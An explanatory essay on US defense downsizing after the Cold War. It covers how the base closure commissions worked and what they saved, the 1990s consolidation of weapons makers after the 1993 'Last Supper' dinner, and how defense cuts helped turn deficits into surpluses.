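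The 1988 law covered only one round. In January 1990 Defense Secretary Cheney issued his own list of bases to close, and Democrats charged that 98 percent of the job losses would fall in their districts. Aspin, then in Congress, rejected the list and said only another commission could produce a fair one. That November Congress created three commissions, to meet in 1991, 1993 and 1995. They were the first under the procedure now known as Base Realignment and Closure, or BRAC, although people usually count 1988 as the first BRAC round.

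### The 1990 procedure

Under the 1990 law, each round followed the same sequence:

1. The Pentagon prepared a plan of the forces it expected to keep and published criteria for choosing bases. Four of the eight criteria concerned military value. One compared costs with savings, and the other three covered the local economy, the capacity of local infrastructure and the environment.
2. The services collected data on their bases. Congress later required the officials who supplied the data to certify that it was accurate and complete to the best of their knowledge.
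3. The secretary of defense sent a list of proposed closures to the commission, and GAO reviewed how the Pentagon had chosen them.
4. The commission held public hearings and could add bases to the list or remove them.
5. The president accepted or refused the whole list. If he refused, the commission could send him a revised version. A second refusal ended the round.
6. Once the president had forwarded the list, Congress had 45 days to pass a joint resolution rejecting all of it. Otherwise the secretary had to complete the closures within six years.

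The main change from 1988 was that the Pentagon made the first proposal, which gave the commission and the public something to check. In 1991 GAO found the Army's recommendations well supported but could not evaluate the Navy's because the documentation was inadequate. Former senator Thomas Eagleton, a member of the 1988 commission, had already accused the Navy of "stonewalling".

Other provisions limited political influence over the commissioners. The president nominated all eight, subject to Senate confirmation, and was to consult congressional leaders of both parties about six of them. No more than a third of the staff could come from the Defense Department. The commissions met only in years without a federal election.

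In the last step of BRAC, the bases on the list closed unless Congress passed a joint resolution to save them. Under the 1977 rules, a base had stayed open unless Congress funded its closure. The resolution needed the signature of the president, who had already approved the list, and overriding a veto would have taken two thirds of both houses. During the debate over the first commission, the Heritage Foundation had warned that requiring Congress to approve the closures would defeat the commission's purpose.

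Opponents of one closure went to court. Represented by Senator Arlen Specter of Pennsylvania, they argued that the commission had used improper criteria and met privately with the Navy, but the Supreme Court ruled unanimously in 1994 that judges could not review closure decisions.

### Why an all-or-nothing list can pass

Suppose a legislature has nine members, five of whom have a base in their district. Closing any one base saves $18 million a year, or $2 million for each district, but costs the base's own district $9 million. If members considered only the base being voted on, every closure would pass eight to one.

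But the five members with bases can trade votes. Voting to keep a colleague's base costs a member's district $2 million in savings, but in return the member gets help protecting a base whose closure would leave the district $7 million worse off. Since the five are a majority, each closure fails by five votes to four. Yet their districts would all be better off if all five bases closed, because each would gain $10 million in savings and lose $9 million.

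Now suppose a commission will close three of the five bases, and nobody knows which. Every district will gain $6 million. A district with a base also has a three-in-five chance of losing $9 million, an expected loss of $5.4 million, so it still gains slightly on average. All nine members therefore have a reason to create the commission. Mayer compares this position to the philosopher John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", behind which people choose rules without knowing how the rules will affect them.

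When the commission publishes its list, three members learn that their districts will each lose $3 million. The other two members with bases now know that theirs are safe, and helping to defeat the list would cost each of their districts $6 million. The list survives by six votes to three. If members could amend the list, those three members could ask their colleagues to spare one base at a time, and the trading would start again.

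The savings are harder to notice in practice than in the example. Few voters reward a member for a slightly smaller defense budget, so real members had weaker reasons to support a closure list. The 1990 law partly avoided this problem because it did not require them to vote for the list.

In July 1991 the House voted 364 to 60 against overturning that year's list of base closures. Members from affected districts could still show their constituents that they had fought the closures. Frank Tejeda of San Antonio, who led the effort to overturn the 1995 list, called his own speech a "primal scream" and probably a "fruitless protest".

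Some members objected that Congress was handing its constitutional responsibilities to the executive branch. Mayer partly shares this concern. He considers the closures overdue and beneficial but calls the commission largely unaccountable. He thinks Congress can safely delegate this much power only on a narrow question where members already agree on the goal. By the late 1980s most members agreed that some bases had to close, but they also had to believe that the commission would choose fairly.

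The commissions overruled some of the Pentagon's choices. In 1991 the commission kept open four bases that Cheney had wanted to close and reduced two others instead of closing them. Lobbying did not always work. Long Beach and Los Angeles spent at least $230,000 defending the Long Beach Naval Shipyard in 1995, but the commission closed it. The services had more influence because they supplied the data and resisted moving their work to bases run by another service.

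### The four rounds and their savings

The table gives the recommendations of each commission and the savings expected at the time, as reported by the Congressional Research Service.

| Round | Recommendations | Expected savings |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 145 bases to close or realign | $694 million a year |
| 1991 | 82 closures and realignments | $1.5 billion a year after 1997, at a cost of $4.1 billion |
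| 1993 | 130 closures and 45 realignments | $2.3 billion a year after 1999, at a cost of about $7 billion |
| 1995 | 79 closures and 26 realignments | $19.3 billion over 20 years |

Most of these sites were small. GAO counted 97 major bases closed in the four rounds, out of about 495 in the country, while the Congressional Research Service counts 98. Bases shrank more slowly than the forces that used them. The Pentagon estimated that it had reduced its domestic infrastructure by about 20 percent, while active troops fell by more than a third between 1985 and 2000.

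Closing a base costs money before it saves any, because the Pentagon has to move people and equipment, put up buildings at their new sites, and clean up the land they leave. According to GAO's *Military Base Closures* (2002), total savings did not exceed total costs until 1998. By the end of fiscal 2001, the Pentagon had spent $22.0 billion and saved $38.7 billion, for a net saving of $16.7 billion. It expected to save $6.6 billion a year after that, about 2 percent of the defense budget at the time.

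These estimates changed from one budget to the next. The figures below are in billions of dollars, and those in the middle column come from GAO's *Military Base Closures* (2001).

| | 1999 budget | 2001 budget | 2002 budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costs through 2001 | 22.9 | 22.2 | 22.0 |
| Savings through 2001 | 37.1 | 37.7 | 38.7 |
| Net savings through 2001 | 14.2 | 15.5 | 16.7 |
| Yearly savings after 2001 | 5.6 | 6.1 | 6.6 |

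Much of the apparent improvement came from bookkeeping. Nearly half of the $1 billion rise in yearly savings came from restating the figures in 2002 rather than 1999 prices. Another fifth was money the Navy had saved but not reported. The fall in costs included $379 million for cleanup, most of which the Pentagon had postponed until after 2001.

GAO audited the Pentagon's figures rather than making its own estimate, and concluded that the savings were real and substantial but the figures were imprecise. In 1998, the Congressional Budget Office independently estimated the savings at about $5 billion a year and considered the Pentagon's figure of $5.6 billion reasonable.

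A more exact figure is hard to obtain because accounting systems record spending, and most of these savings are spending that never happened. The services estimated the savings when they first planned each closure and seldom revised the estimates, even if the closure didn't go as planned. Officials told GAO that updating them would take a lot of work and was not a priority.

Some disputes were about whether a base had really closed. Business Executives for National Security, a Washington study group, claimed in 1994 that 26 of the 67 major bases due to close had reopened or never closed. One was Carswell Air Force Base in Texas, which the Navy took over after the Air Force left. The group said maintaining it cost $197 million a year. The Pentagon put the figure at $15 million and pointed out that the Navy had closed three other stations to move there.

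### Environmental cleanup

The Pentagon's figure of $16.7 billion in net savings through 2001 left out two large costs. Federal agencies had spent $1.5 billion helping the affected communities and workers, and the Pentagon expected to spend another $3.5 billion on cleanup after 2001. Subtracting both would reduce the net savings to $11.7 billion. However, the closures were saving $6.6 billion a year, which would make up that $5 billion in about nine months.

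Cleanup had cost about $7 billion by 2001, nearly a third of all closure costs. The expected total of $10.5 billion was within the range of estimates GAO had reported in 1996, but the expected cost after 2001 had grown by $1.1 billion in three years. The Pentagon argued that it would have had to clean up much of this pollution even if the bases had stayed open. This is a fair reason to leave some of the cost out of the calculation, though closure probably brought the work forward and sometimes subjected it to stricter standards.

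Pollution also delayed the reuse of the land. The Superfund law generally barred the government from transferring contaminated property out of federal ownership until it had taken the necessary cleanup measures. By September 2001 the Pentagon had transferred only 42 percent of the 518,500 acres it no longer needed. GAO examined 51 bases that each had at least 500 acres left to transfer, and officials cited cleanup as a cause of delay at 40 of them. At some Army bases, unexploded shells made it impossible to set a date.

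The land brought in little money. The Pentagon first expected to earn $4.1 billion from property sales but had cut that estimate to $1.2 billion by 1994. The 2001 budget put total revenue at $300 million, including leases and other payments. Other parts of the government kept much of the land, and Congress allowed the Pentagon to give property to communities at little or no cost to help them recover.

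Cleanup at BRAC sites is still unfinished a quarter of a century after the deadline for the last of the four rounds. The House defense bill for fiscal 2027 authorizes $422 million for it, according to the House Armed Services Committee Democrats.

### Kelly and McClellan

In 1995 the Air Force had five large aircraft repair depots, with more total capacity than it needed. The Pentagon proposed keeping all five open with less work at each. The commission instead voted to close the depots at Kelly Air Force Base in San Antonio and McClellan Air Force Base near Sacramento and to send their work to the other three, in Utah, Oklahoma and Georgia. According to Mayer, more than 20,000 civilian jobs were at stake, in two states that both parties considered important in the 1996 presidential election.

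President Clinton could save the two depots only by refusing the entire list. He approved it in July 1995. The bases would officially close, but his administration planned to keep most of the jobs there by hiring private contractors to do the same work. Clinton warned Congress not to interfere. That October he told workers at Kelly that it would keep all its jobs for five years and more than two thirds of them for eight.

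Clinton justified treating the two states differently by saying that California, which had about 15 percent of the military workforce, had borne about half of the job losses in earlier rounds. The Pentagon also believed that closing the depots would disrupt Air Force operations. But the commission had already considered the two depots, and the law did not allow a president to change individual decisions. Leaving the work in place would also keep the other three depots underused, which was the problem the commission was trying to solve. Supporters of BRAC saw the plan as election politics.

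In September 1995, 75 members of the House voted to reject the list, more than in any earlier round but far too few to succeed. In 1997, members with depots in their districts tried to block private companies from doing repair work at Kelly and McClellan, but settled for a competition between companies and the government depots. In April 1998, a leaked memo from the acting Air Force secretary, Whitten Peters, suggested that the White House was encouraging Lockheed Martin to bid for the Sacramento work and keep it in California. Representative Norman Sisisky told Peters that the memo had "absolutely destroyed any chance" of new closure rounds. Lockheed Martin bid and lost to a team of the Utah depot and Boeing.

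The two closures saved $381 million through 2001, according to the Air Force, which had left them out of its earlier estimates because it did not know who would do the bases' work. The greater damage was that members of Congress lost confidence that a president would leave the commission's decisions alone.

### The refusals and the 2005 round

Congress voted down requests for new rounds in 1997, 1998 and 1999. Mayer attributes this largely to the depot dispute, but he also notes that the easiest bases to close were gone and that the budget deficit, which had made members willing to accept closures, was turning into a surplus. Congress kept refusing later presidents, so the dispute over Kelly and McClellan cannot be the whole explanation.

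In December 2001 Congress agreed to another round of closures but put it off until 2005. The Pentagon used that round to reorganize its forces as well as to shed property, moving many units and headquarters into new buildings. Costs rose from an estimated $21 billion to about $35 billion. GAO later calculated that the expected net savings over 20 years had fallen from about $36 billion to about $10 billion.

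That record gave opponents of further closures a new argument. Christopher Carnduff's 2015 Marine Corps staff college paper, *Convincing Congress to Authorize Defense Base Realignment and Closure*, reports that Congress rejected the Pentagon's request every year, arguing that earlier rounds had saved less than promised and that the timing was wrong. The claim about savings fits the 2005 round much better than the first four, for which the Pentagon had been raising its savings estimates.

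The Pentagon kept asking for closures because it believed it still had too much property. Roll Call's *It's Never Easy to Close Military Bases* (2014) quotes an estimate by defense officials that more than 25 percent of bases and facilities were surplus. *Congress Can Save Taxpayers Billions By Closing Unneeded Bases* (Marchand 2017), an opinion article from a group that campaigns for lower spending, put the figure at 19 percent. Congress refused again in 2017, although John McCain and Jack Reed, the senior Republican and Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, had offered their own proposal. The following spring, *Another BRAC Now* (Smith and Preble 2018) called for a new round.

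As of October 2026, there is no sign that Congress is about to authorize a new base-closure commission. That would require a new law, and without one the 1977 rules again govern major closures. The readiness subcommittee's draft for the fiscal 2027 defense bill, in the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, has one section on base closure, which only funds earlier rounds. The House passed its bill 216 to 212 on July 22, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA*. Senate Democrats blocked their chamber's version that month in protest over the war with Iran, and according to War on the Rocks' *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight*, it has not advanced since.

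Members of Congress are still protecting individual facilities. Kime (2026) reports in *Draft defense bill would halt cuts, closures of military health facilities* that House members want to stop the Pentagon from closing military hospitals and clinics or reducing their services.

The Pentagon, which the administration now calls the Department of War, is seeking another way to dispose of property. In August it asked Congress for authority to sell military real estate and lease back, for up to 50 years, what it still needs, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW Submits Legislative Proposal to Sell Military Property to Fund Golden Dome*. The secretary would choose what to sell, without an independent commission, and give the defense committees at least 14 days' notice. The Pentagon also wants a site for a large new base. States have until December 1 to offer sites, according to UA.News' *Pentagon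 to choose site for new US base by June 2027*.

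## Why did the defense industry shrink to a few large firms?

Most arms factories belonged to private companies, which could close them without a commission or an act of Congress. After the steep fall in procurement, these companies had far more plants than their orders required. Over the decade, many of the best-known firms merged or sold their defense businesses. Popular accounts often trace this consolidation to a single dinner at the Pentagon in 1993.

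### The Last Supper

Defense Secretary Les Aspin and his deputy, William Perry, invited the heads of 20 to 25 defense companies to dinner in the secretary's dining room. The dinner is often dated to July 21, 1993, but Norman Augustine, who then ran the aerospace company Martin Marietta, placed it in the fall of that year on WBUR's 2023 radio program *The last supper*. Augustine sat next to Aspin and asked why they were all there. Aspin replied that Augustine would soon find out and probably wouldn't like it.

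After dinner Perry showed a chart of how many companies the Pentagon expected to be able to keep in business for each of 16 kinds of military equipment. The number was one for seven kinds and two for six. Perry told his guests that he wanted only half as many prime contractors to remain in five years, according to *Mergers and Acquisitions in the Defense Industrial Base*, a 1998 article by Bell, an Air Force officer. A prime contractor deals directly with the government for a weapon system and manages the suppliers below it. An internal Pentagon study that year had concluded that the country needed two makers of fighter aircraft instead of five, and one maker of bombers instead of three. Jacques Gansler, who later ran weapons buying at the Pentagon, described the study in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Distillation of the Defense Industry* (1998).

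Aspin and Perry refused to choose which companies would survive. Perry later said he expected some to go out of business and that the Pentagon would "stand by and watch it happen". When a reporter asked Augustine about the dinner, he called it a last supper, and it became known by that name.

Much of the message was old. In 1992 Donald Yockey, the Bush administration's acquisition chief, had told defense executives that mergers were inevitable and that the Pentagon would not pick winners. *The Myths of the Last Supper* (Mullins 2025), a report for the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a university research center, argues that the Bush and Clinton administrations differed mainly in what they thought the government should do about mergers. Cheney wanted to leave the industry alone. Perry thought companies would lose important skills and research unless the government encouraged them to combine.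 Under Perry, the Pentagon supported mergers with money and help in antitrust reviews.

### "Payoffs for layoffs"

Merging two weapons makers costs money at first, because the new company has to close plants, move equipment and pay severance to workers. The savings come later as lower overhead, and much of them go to the government, because on many contracts it pays the company's actual costs plus a fee. A company that paid the whole cost of restructuring would therefore lose much of the benefit to the government.

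In July 1993 the Pentagon concluded after a policy review that contractors could charge restructuring costs to the government if this served the government's interest. John Deutch, the acquisition chief who approved the policy, told Congress that refusing to pay would discourage sensible downsizing. He estimated that the savings would be 1.5 to 7 times the costs. Critics called the policy "payoffs for layoffs" because the government was helping to pay for mergers that eliminated jobs.

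Bell reports that by March 1997 the Pentagon had let contractors claim more than $700 million on the expectation of nearly $4 billion in savings. That forecast amounts to more than five dollars saved for every dollar spent, but if a merger would have happened without the policy, the government paid for savings it would have received anyway.

The reimbursements were probably too small to explain the mergers. Boeing agreed to pay about $14 billion for McDonnell Douglas, twenty times what all contractors together had claimed in reimbursements by early 1997.

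Help with antitrust law may have mattered more. In November 1992 Martin Marietta announced it would buy General Electric's aerospace division, and antitrust officials made the deal difficult. Augustine told WBUR that he went to the Pentagon and said that if it wanted the industry to consolidate, it had better tell its friends in the government "to get with the program". He said those officials cooperated after that.

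### The mergers, and the one the government stopped

Four sets of deals created most of the new giants. Northrop bought Grumman in 1994, after outbidding Martin Marietta. Lockheed and Martin Marietta merged in 1995. In 1997 Boeing took over McDonnell Douglas, and Raytheon bought Hughes Aircraft and the defense business of Texas Instruments. Among the many smaller purchases, Brookings' *Merger Mania* lists Northrop's acquisition of Westinghouse's defense division, Hughes's of General Dynamics' missile division and Raytheon's of E-Systems.

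On July 3, 1997, Lockheed Martin announced that it would buy Northrop Grumman for about $11 billion. The combined company would have received 28 percent of the Pentagon's budget for procurement and research. In 1998 the Justice Department, with the Pentagon's support, sued to stop the deal, and the companies never merged.

Air & Space Forces Magazine reported at the time that officials were more worried about what the new company would make than about its size. Lockheed Martin built fighters, and both companies made radars and electronic-warfare equipment, which detects or jams an enemy's sensors. Economists call it vertical integration when one company builds both the aircraft and the equipment inside it. Such a company can choose its own equipment even if a rival's is better, and it can refuse to sell that equipment to competing aircraft makers. The government asked Lockheed Martin to sell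 some of its electronics businesses, and the company declined.

Gansler said the decision did not change policy, since the Pentagon had always meant to preserve competition, and a merger that cut the number of suppliers from two to one would obviously go too far. This is hard to reconcile with Perry's 1993 chart, which showed the industry that it should expect a single supplier in seven of 16 categories. Augustine accepted that officials could change the rules but complained that nobody had told the companies. But there had been public signs of a change. According to WBUR, William Cohen, who became defense secretary in early 1997, raised concerns about declining competition at his confirmation hearings. The day before Lockheed Martin's announcement, Joel Klein, the new head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, promised to do what was necessary to preserve competition.

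### What "51 to 5" counts

The most common summary of these events is that the number of prime contractors fell from 51 to 5. The Department of Defense's *State of Competition within the Defense Industrial Base* (2022) repeats it and names the five as Lockheed Martin, Raytheon, General Dynamics, Northrop Grumman and Boeing. It cites a 2002 report by a federal commission on the aerospace industry.

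The figure dates back to at least July 1998, when Air & Space Forces Magazine wrote that five large aerospace companies consisted of what had been 51 separate companies in 1984. The five were Lockheed Martin, Boeing, Northrop Grumman, Raytheon and Litton; the list did not include General Dynamics. The magazine described nearly all of the 51 as major prime contractors or subcontractors, so the figure did not originally count only primes. Bell gives a similar figure, reporting that the five largest contractors at the end of 1996 had absorbed at least 50 "business units" since the early 1980s, about 30 of them since the early 1990s.

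A count that starts with the five surviving companies and adds up everything they bought necessarily ends at five. It omits other companies that stayed independent from both the starting and final totals. So although it can show how much the five absorbed, it cannot show how many competitors the Pentagon had in 1984 or how many remained.

The dates of the decline have also changed in retelling. The Pentagon's 2022 report places the whole decline in the 1990s. A law firm's summary of that report, Clifford Chance's *Department of Defense Releases Report on State of Competition* (2022), gives 51 contractors in 1990 and five in 2015. A library blog post, mplgovinfo's *Final Report* (2021), quotes the 2002 commission as counting more than 70 suppliers in 1980 and five prime contractors at the time of the commission's report, but the 1980 figure includes suppliers of all kinds.

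Counting the companies that make each type of weapon gives a better picture. These figures come from the Pentagon's 2022 report.

| | 1990 | 1998 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tactical missiles | 13 | 3 | 3 |
| Fixed-wing aircraft | 8 | 3 | 3 |
| Satellites | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| Surface ships | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Expendable launch vehicles | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Tactical wheeled vehicles | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| Helicopters | 4 | 3 | 3 |
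| Tracked combat vehicles | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Strategic missiles | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Torpedoes | 3 | 2 | 2 |

If a company counts once for each type of weapon it makes, the number of suppliers fell from 62 in 1990 to 31 in 1998 and 25 in 2020. Halving in eight years is a drastic change, but much smaller than a fall from 51 to 5. The table also has faults, such as listing only Boeing and Lockheed Martin for launch vehicles in 2020, when SpaceX was already launching military satellites.

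*The Impact of Industry Consolidation on Government Procurement* (Carril and Duggan, 2018) reports that the five largest contractors' share of the Pentagon's contract dollars rose from 21.7 percent in 1990 to 31.3 percent in 2000. Those dollars paid for everything from food to computer support, which many other companies sell. The Pentagon had far fewer choices when buying fighter aircraft than the overall share suggests.

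### Did the Pentagon cause the consolidation?

The number of weapons makers had been falling for decades before the dinner. By Bell's figures, the country went from 26 aircraft manufacturers at the end of the Second World War to seven in 1994, and from 16 tank manufacturers to two. According to a RAND study, the number of prime contractors for military aircraft fell from 11 in 1960 to three in the early 2000s.

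Mullins concentrates on the 1980s. She cites a 1989 CSIS study that estimated the number of companies supplying the Pentagon in key sectors fell from 118,489 in 1982 to 38,007 in 1987. Defense budgets were close to their peak in those years, so cuts cannot explain the loss. Mullins blames foreign competition, which was taking American manufacturers' commercial customers. In 1981 the Reagan administration ended a subsidy that had covered half the difference in cost between American and foreign shipyards. By 1985, military work made up 93 percent of the value of the yards' new construction and repairs. The defense share of aircraft production rose from 43 percent in 1977 to 66 percent in 1985. Lockheed and Martin Marietta fought off takeovers in the 1980s, which left them with more debt and more dependent on the Pentagon.

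This history explains why the industry was so vulnerable when the budget fell. It is weaker evidence about the mergers of the 1990s, because most of the 80,000 lost suppliers must have been small firms, and the large companies that merged after 1993 were still independent in 1987.

Two statistical studies link the mergers to trends in the wider economy. Nayantara Hensel, whose 2007 work Mullins summarizes, found that the frequency of defense mergers followed the general merger trend more closely than it followed defense spending. Ryan Brady and Victoria Greenfield, economists at the US Naval Academy, built on her research in *Competing Explanations of U.S. Defense Industry Consolidation in the 1990s*. They tested for structural breaks, which are dates when the pattern in the data changes abruptly. If Perry's encouragement had set off the mergers, the defense data should show a break soon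 after 1993 and the data for other industries should not. Brady and Greenfield found breaks in the defense data in the early 1980s and throughout the 1990s, at roughly the same times as changes in the wider economy. They concluded that the industry would have consolidated "with or without DoD's explicit approval".

Both studies are better at showing when mergers happened than why. Outlays poorly measure the pressure on companies because they lag behind Congress's decisions, and managers merge in response to the orders they expect rather than the payments they are receiving. Mergers would therefore track outlays only weakly even if fear of future cuts had driven them. A shrinking defense budget could also have given companies the motive to merge while a stock market that favored mergers supplied the money. Industry spokesmen quoted by Brookings gave both reasons at the time.

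Other evidence supports the budget explanation. The Pentagon's 2022 report cites a consultants' study that found defense mergers and acquisitions averaged $10 to $11 billion a year when defense spending was falling, and $4.5 billion a year during the nine years of spending growth after September 2001. GAO's *Defense Industry* (1998) also attributes the consolidation to the decline in spending since 1985. Neither source separates the effect of the budget from that of the 1990s merger boom.

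None of this settles how much the Pentagon's own policy mattered. Companies had been buying and selling defense businesses since 1986, and Martin Marietta's purchase of GE Aerospace came before the dinner. This weakens the case of those who think the policy mattered most, including several think-tank writers whom Mullins quotes, because they regard the dinner as the start of the shift to a handful of suppliers. But Brady and Greenfield's conclusion probably goes too far in the other direction. In 1998 the government showed that it could stop a large merger, after letting several others through. With stricter reviews after 1993, the industry would still have shrunk because there was too little work for everyone, but more companies might have left the business or closed plants, and fewer might have joined their largest rivals. Mullins accepts that the Pentagon may have sped up the process and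 helped some mergers avoid antitrust challenges that they deserved.

### Effects on competition and cost

Augustine defended the mergers by arguing that the Pentagon could no longer have ten strong competitors and had to choose between ten weak ones and two strong ones. He said the merger that created his own company, Lockheed Martin, had eliminated 14 million square feet of unneeded factory space and saved $1.8 billion a year, most of which would go to the government. He also likened the savings to those from closing military bases, although the Pentagon expected the closures to save about three times as much.

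The economists Carril and Duggan conducted the most careful test of the effects. They sorted records of 4.3 million contract actions from fiscal 1985 through 2001 into 97 markets, such as guided missiles or research and development. They measured concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of each company's percentage share of a market. The index is 10,000 for a monopoly and 1,000 for a market split equally among ten companies.

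Comparing concentrated markets with competitive ones would not have been enough. A company might dominate a market because it had invented something better, and the Pentagon might then skip competitive bidding for the same reason. Carril and Duggan therefore used only the increase in concentration that a merger would produce by simple arithmetic. If companies with shares *a* and *b* merge and nothing else changes, the index rises by

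(*a* + *b*)² − *a*² − *b*² = 2*ab*.

The same merger can therefore greatly increase concentration in one market and barely affect it in another. Before they merged, Lockheed had 21.62 percent of the guided-missile market and Martin Marietta had 4.86 percent, so the predicted rise in the index was about 210 points. In the market for weapons such as guns, Martin Marietta had 20.68 percent but Lockheed had only 0.02 percent, so the predicted rise was less than one point. In the first year after the merger, the index rose by about 400 points for guided missiles and 60 for weapons. Across all the markets and the four sets of mergers, the actual increases were on average close to the predicted ones.

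The results are easiest to follow for a merger of two companies with 10 percent of a market each, which raises the index by 200 points:

- The share of contract dollars awarded without competition, or after only one bid, rose by 7.5 percentage points, from an average of 42 percent.
- The share spent through cost-plus contracts rose by 5.5 points, from an average of 15 percent. Under these contracts the government pays the company's costs and adds a fee, whereas under a fixed-price contract the company bears any overrun.
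- Total spending in the market fell by 6.5 percent.

Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman were blocked from merging, and the markets they shared did not change in the same way as markets where mergers went through. This suggests that companies were not simply merging in markets where competition was about to decline anyway.

Contract records do not show what each weapon cost, so Carril and Duggan also studied 194 major weapons programs. They compared the programs of companies that merged to those of companies that did not, before and after the mergers. Estimated total costs rose by 1 to 2 percent more for the merged companies' programs, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Annual cost growth seemed to slow by about 2 percentage points, but that could also have been chance.

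This result does not rule out that the mergers raised prices, although it is often taken to mean that they did not. Carril and Duggan could rule out only increases in annual cost growth of more than 2.5 percentage points. The average program's costs were growing by 2.8 percent a year, so a merger could have nearly doubled that rate without the study detecting it. Only 30 of the affected programs had data from both before and after a merger, and all of those were already under way when their contractors merged. A company's power over prices would matter more when firms compete to build the next aircraft, because the government then has fewer bidders to choose from.

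Carril and Duggan suggest that the government kept prices down because it was the only customer for many of these products and the companies depended on it for future orders. An earlier study by Hensel was more favorable to the mergers. Among programs whose unit costs changed after a merger, she found that costs fell in more programs than they rose. But she did not compare these programs with ones whose contractors had not merged, so other causes could explain the savings.

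GAO reported in April 1998 that the industry was more concentrated than at any time in more than half a century. It found little evidence of harm to current programs, mainly because many of the mergers were recent. GAO was more concerned that the Pentagon knew too little about its smaller suppliers to notice problems developing among them. The Pentagon expressed greater concern about consolidation in a 2022 report. It still found no strong link between consolidation and higher prices, but warned that companies with few rivals have less reason to innovate and that a single failure can stop production.

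According to the same report, companies competed for 58 percent of the Pentagon's contract dollars in fiscal 2014 and 50 percent in 2020, but for only 15 to 40 percent in the categories that cover major weapons and equipment. Mergers only partly explain the low share for weapons. Once a company has won the contract to develop an aircraft, the Pentagon usually has to buy additional aircraft, upgrades and many of the spare parts from the same company.

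### Surge capacity and the ammunition plants

Surge capacity, the ability to raise military production quickly, looks like waste in peacetime because it consists of idle machines, spare floor space and underused workers. In June 1993, the Pentagon's policy still included being able to rebuild the arms industry in a national emergency. Five years later, Gansler told Air & Space Forces Magazine that surge capacity was unnecessary for aircraft, ships and tanks, because they would take longer to build than a future war would last. He made an exception for munitions and spare parts, which he hoped to make as far as possible on production lines that also served civilian customers, so that the government would not have to pay for idle factories.

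Ammunition plants closed in large numbers all the same. Mullins, citing the Army's history of the industry, gives these figures:

| | 1990 | 2001 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government ammunition sites | 28 | 13 | −54% |
| Contractor ammunition sites | 163 | 69 | −58% |

Some of the government sites closed through the base closure rounds. The Army had similarly let its plants decay after the Second World War, and had to reopen them for the Korean War. In 1955 the Army's ordnance chief warned that private companies would not maintain plants that made no profit. By 1965 the Army had kept 26 of 40 plants, only eight of them working, and the shortages of 1950 returned as the war in Vietnam grew.

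Mullins thinks the loss of surge capacity had older and broader causes than the Last Supper, which several recent writers blame. From the late 1970s, American manufacturers copied Toyota's "just-in-time" system, in which parts arrive when a factory needs them and nobody pays to store a reserve. The Pentagon favored the lowest price and wrote contracts that paid nothing for spare capacity. The government also increasingly handed its own production to private companies.

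For ammunition, the evidence supports her. The government chose which of its own plants to close, and mergers among aircraft and missile companies did not force it to close them. For other weapons, she separates consolidation too sharply from the loss of capacity. The Pentagon encouraged mergers to eliminate excess capacity. Augustine argued for them on the grounds that two full factories are more efficient than four half-full ones, but a half-full factory can double its output in a war.

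The political scientists Eugene Gholz and Harvey Sapolsky found in 1999 that defense companies had merged but kept their production lines open. How the government cut its orders helps explain why. According to Mullins, Congress stopped Cheney from canceling whole programs, and the Clinton administration stretched programs over more years instead of ending them. A line that builds fewer aircraft each year still needs its building, tools and skilled workers, and closing it would eliminate jobs in some member of Congress's district, as closing a base would. Some plants did close, including 14 million square feet at Lockheed Martin. But where Gholz and Sapolsky are right, the mergers saved less money than the Pentagon had hoped and destroyed less capacity than later critics claimed.

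### The dinner in today's procurement debates

Concern about weapons production has returned with the latest rise in military spending, and technology companies that want to sell to the Pentagon cite the Last Supper in their case. Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the software company Palantir, wrote in 2024 that the dinner's most important result was "the decoupling of commercial innovation from defense", which he said drove inventive founders and engineers out of military work. Palantir and others have called for a "First Breakfast", in which the Pentagon would buy more commercial technology and give start-ups a larger role. Similar ideas had support in the government by March 2025, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered changes in how the Pentagon buys software.

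Mullins's 2025 report is largely an answer to this argument. She points out that IBM and other commercial companies were already declining to compete for Pentagon contracts in the late 1980s, and that Perry wanted closer ties with commercial technology. In 1986 he led the weapons-buying work of a presidential commission that recommended using more commercial products. A 1994 law, passed while he was defense secretary, required officials to prefer commercial goods wherever practicable. She argues that if thirty years of such reforms have not brought the newest technology into the Pentagon, more of them are unlikely to. She puts more blame on the loss of the people who manage contracts. The Pentagon's acquisition workforce shrank by half between 1989 and 1999.

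The separation Sankar describes between commercial and defense work did take place, and the merger record supports him more than Mullins allows. General Electric, Westinghouse and Texas Instruments, which all had large commercial businesses, sold major defense divisions to defense specialists in the 1990s. That left fewer companies with engineers working for both commercial and military customers. The dinner cannot account for all of this, since General Electric had already agreed to sell in 1992.

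His remedy is harder to judge. Palantir would gain from the changes it proposes, and Mullins, a former adviser to the deputy secretary of defense in the Biden administration, favors a larger role for the government. She concedes that the earlier reforms may have failed because they did not go far enough, and the technology companies believe something similar. Hiring more skilled buyers would help under either explanation, because the Pentagon needs people who can tell whether a new company's product works.

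## Where did the money go, and what happened to workers and towns?

Most of the money the United States saved on defense went toward reducing federal borrowing. The government ran a deficit of 4.7 percent of GDP in fiscal 1992 and a surplus of 2.4 percent in fiscal 2000. Lower defense spending accounts for a little over a quarter of that improvement. Taxpayers across the country shared the benefit, mostly without noticing it, while a much smaller number of workers, service members and towns bore the losses.

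### From deficits to surpluses

The table's figures come from *Fiscal Policy and Social Security Policy During the 1990s* (Elmendorf, Liebman and Wilcox, 2001). All amounts are percentages of GDP, and the last column shows how each change affected the budget balance. The rows for other receipts, other programs and interest are remainders calculated from their totals.

| | 1992 | 2000 | Effect on the balance |
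|---|---|---|---|
| Individual income taxes | 7.7 | 10.2 | +2.5 |
| Other receipts | 9.8 | 10.4 | +0.6 |
| Defense | 4.9 | 3.0 | +1.9 |
| Entitlements, such as Social Security and Medicare | 11.5 | 10.5 | +1.0 |
| Other programs, net | 2.6 | 2.4 | +0.2 |
| Interest | 3.2 | 2.3 | +0.9 |
| Budget balance | −4.7 | +2.4 | +7.1 |

Defense contributed 1.9 of the 7.1 points, or 27 percent, and higher tax receipts contributed 3.1 points, or 44 percent. The defense savings also reduced government borrowing, which accounts for some of the interest savings.

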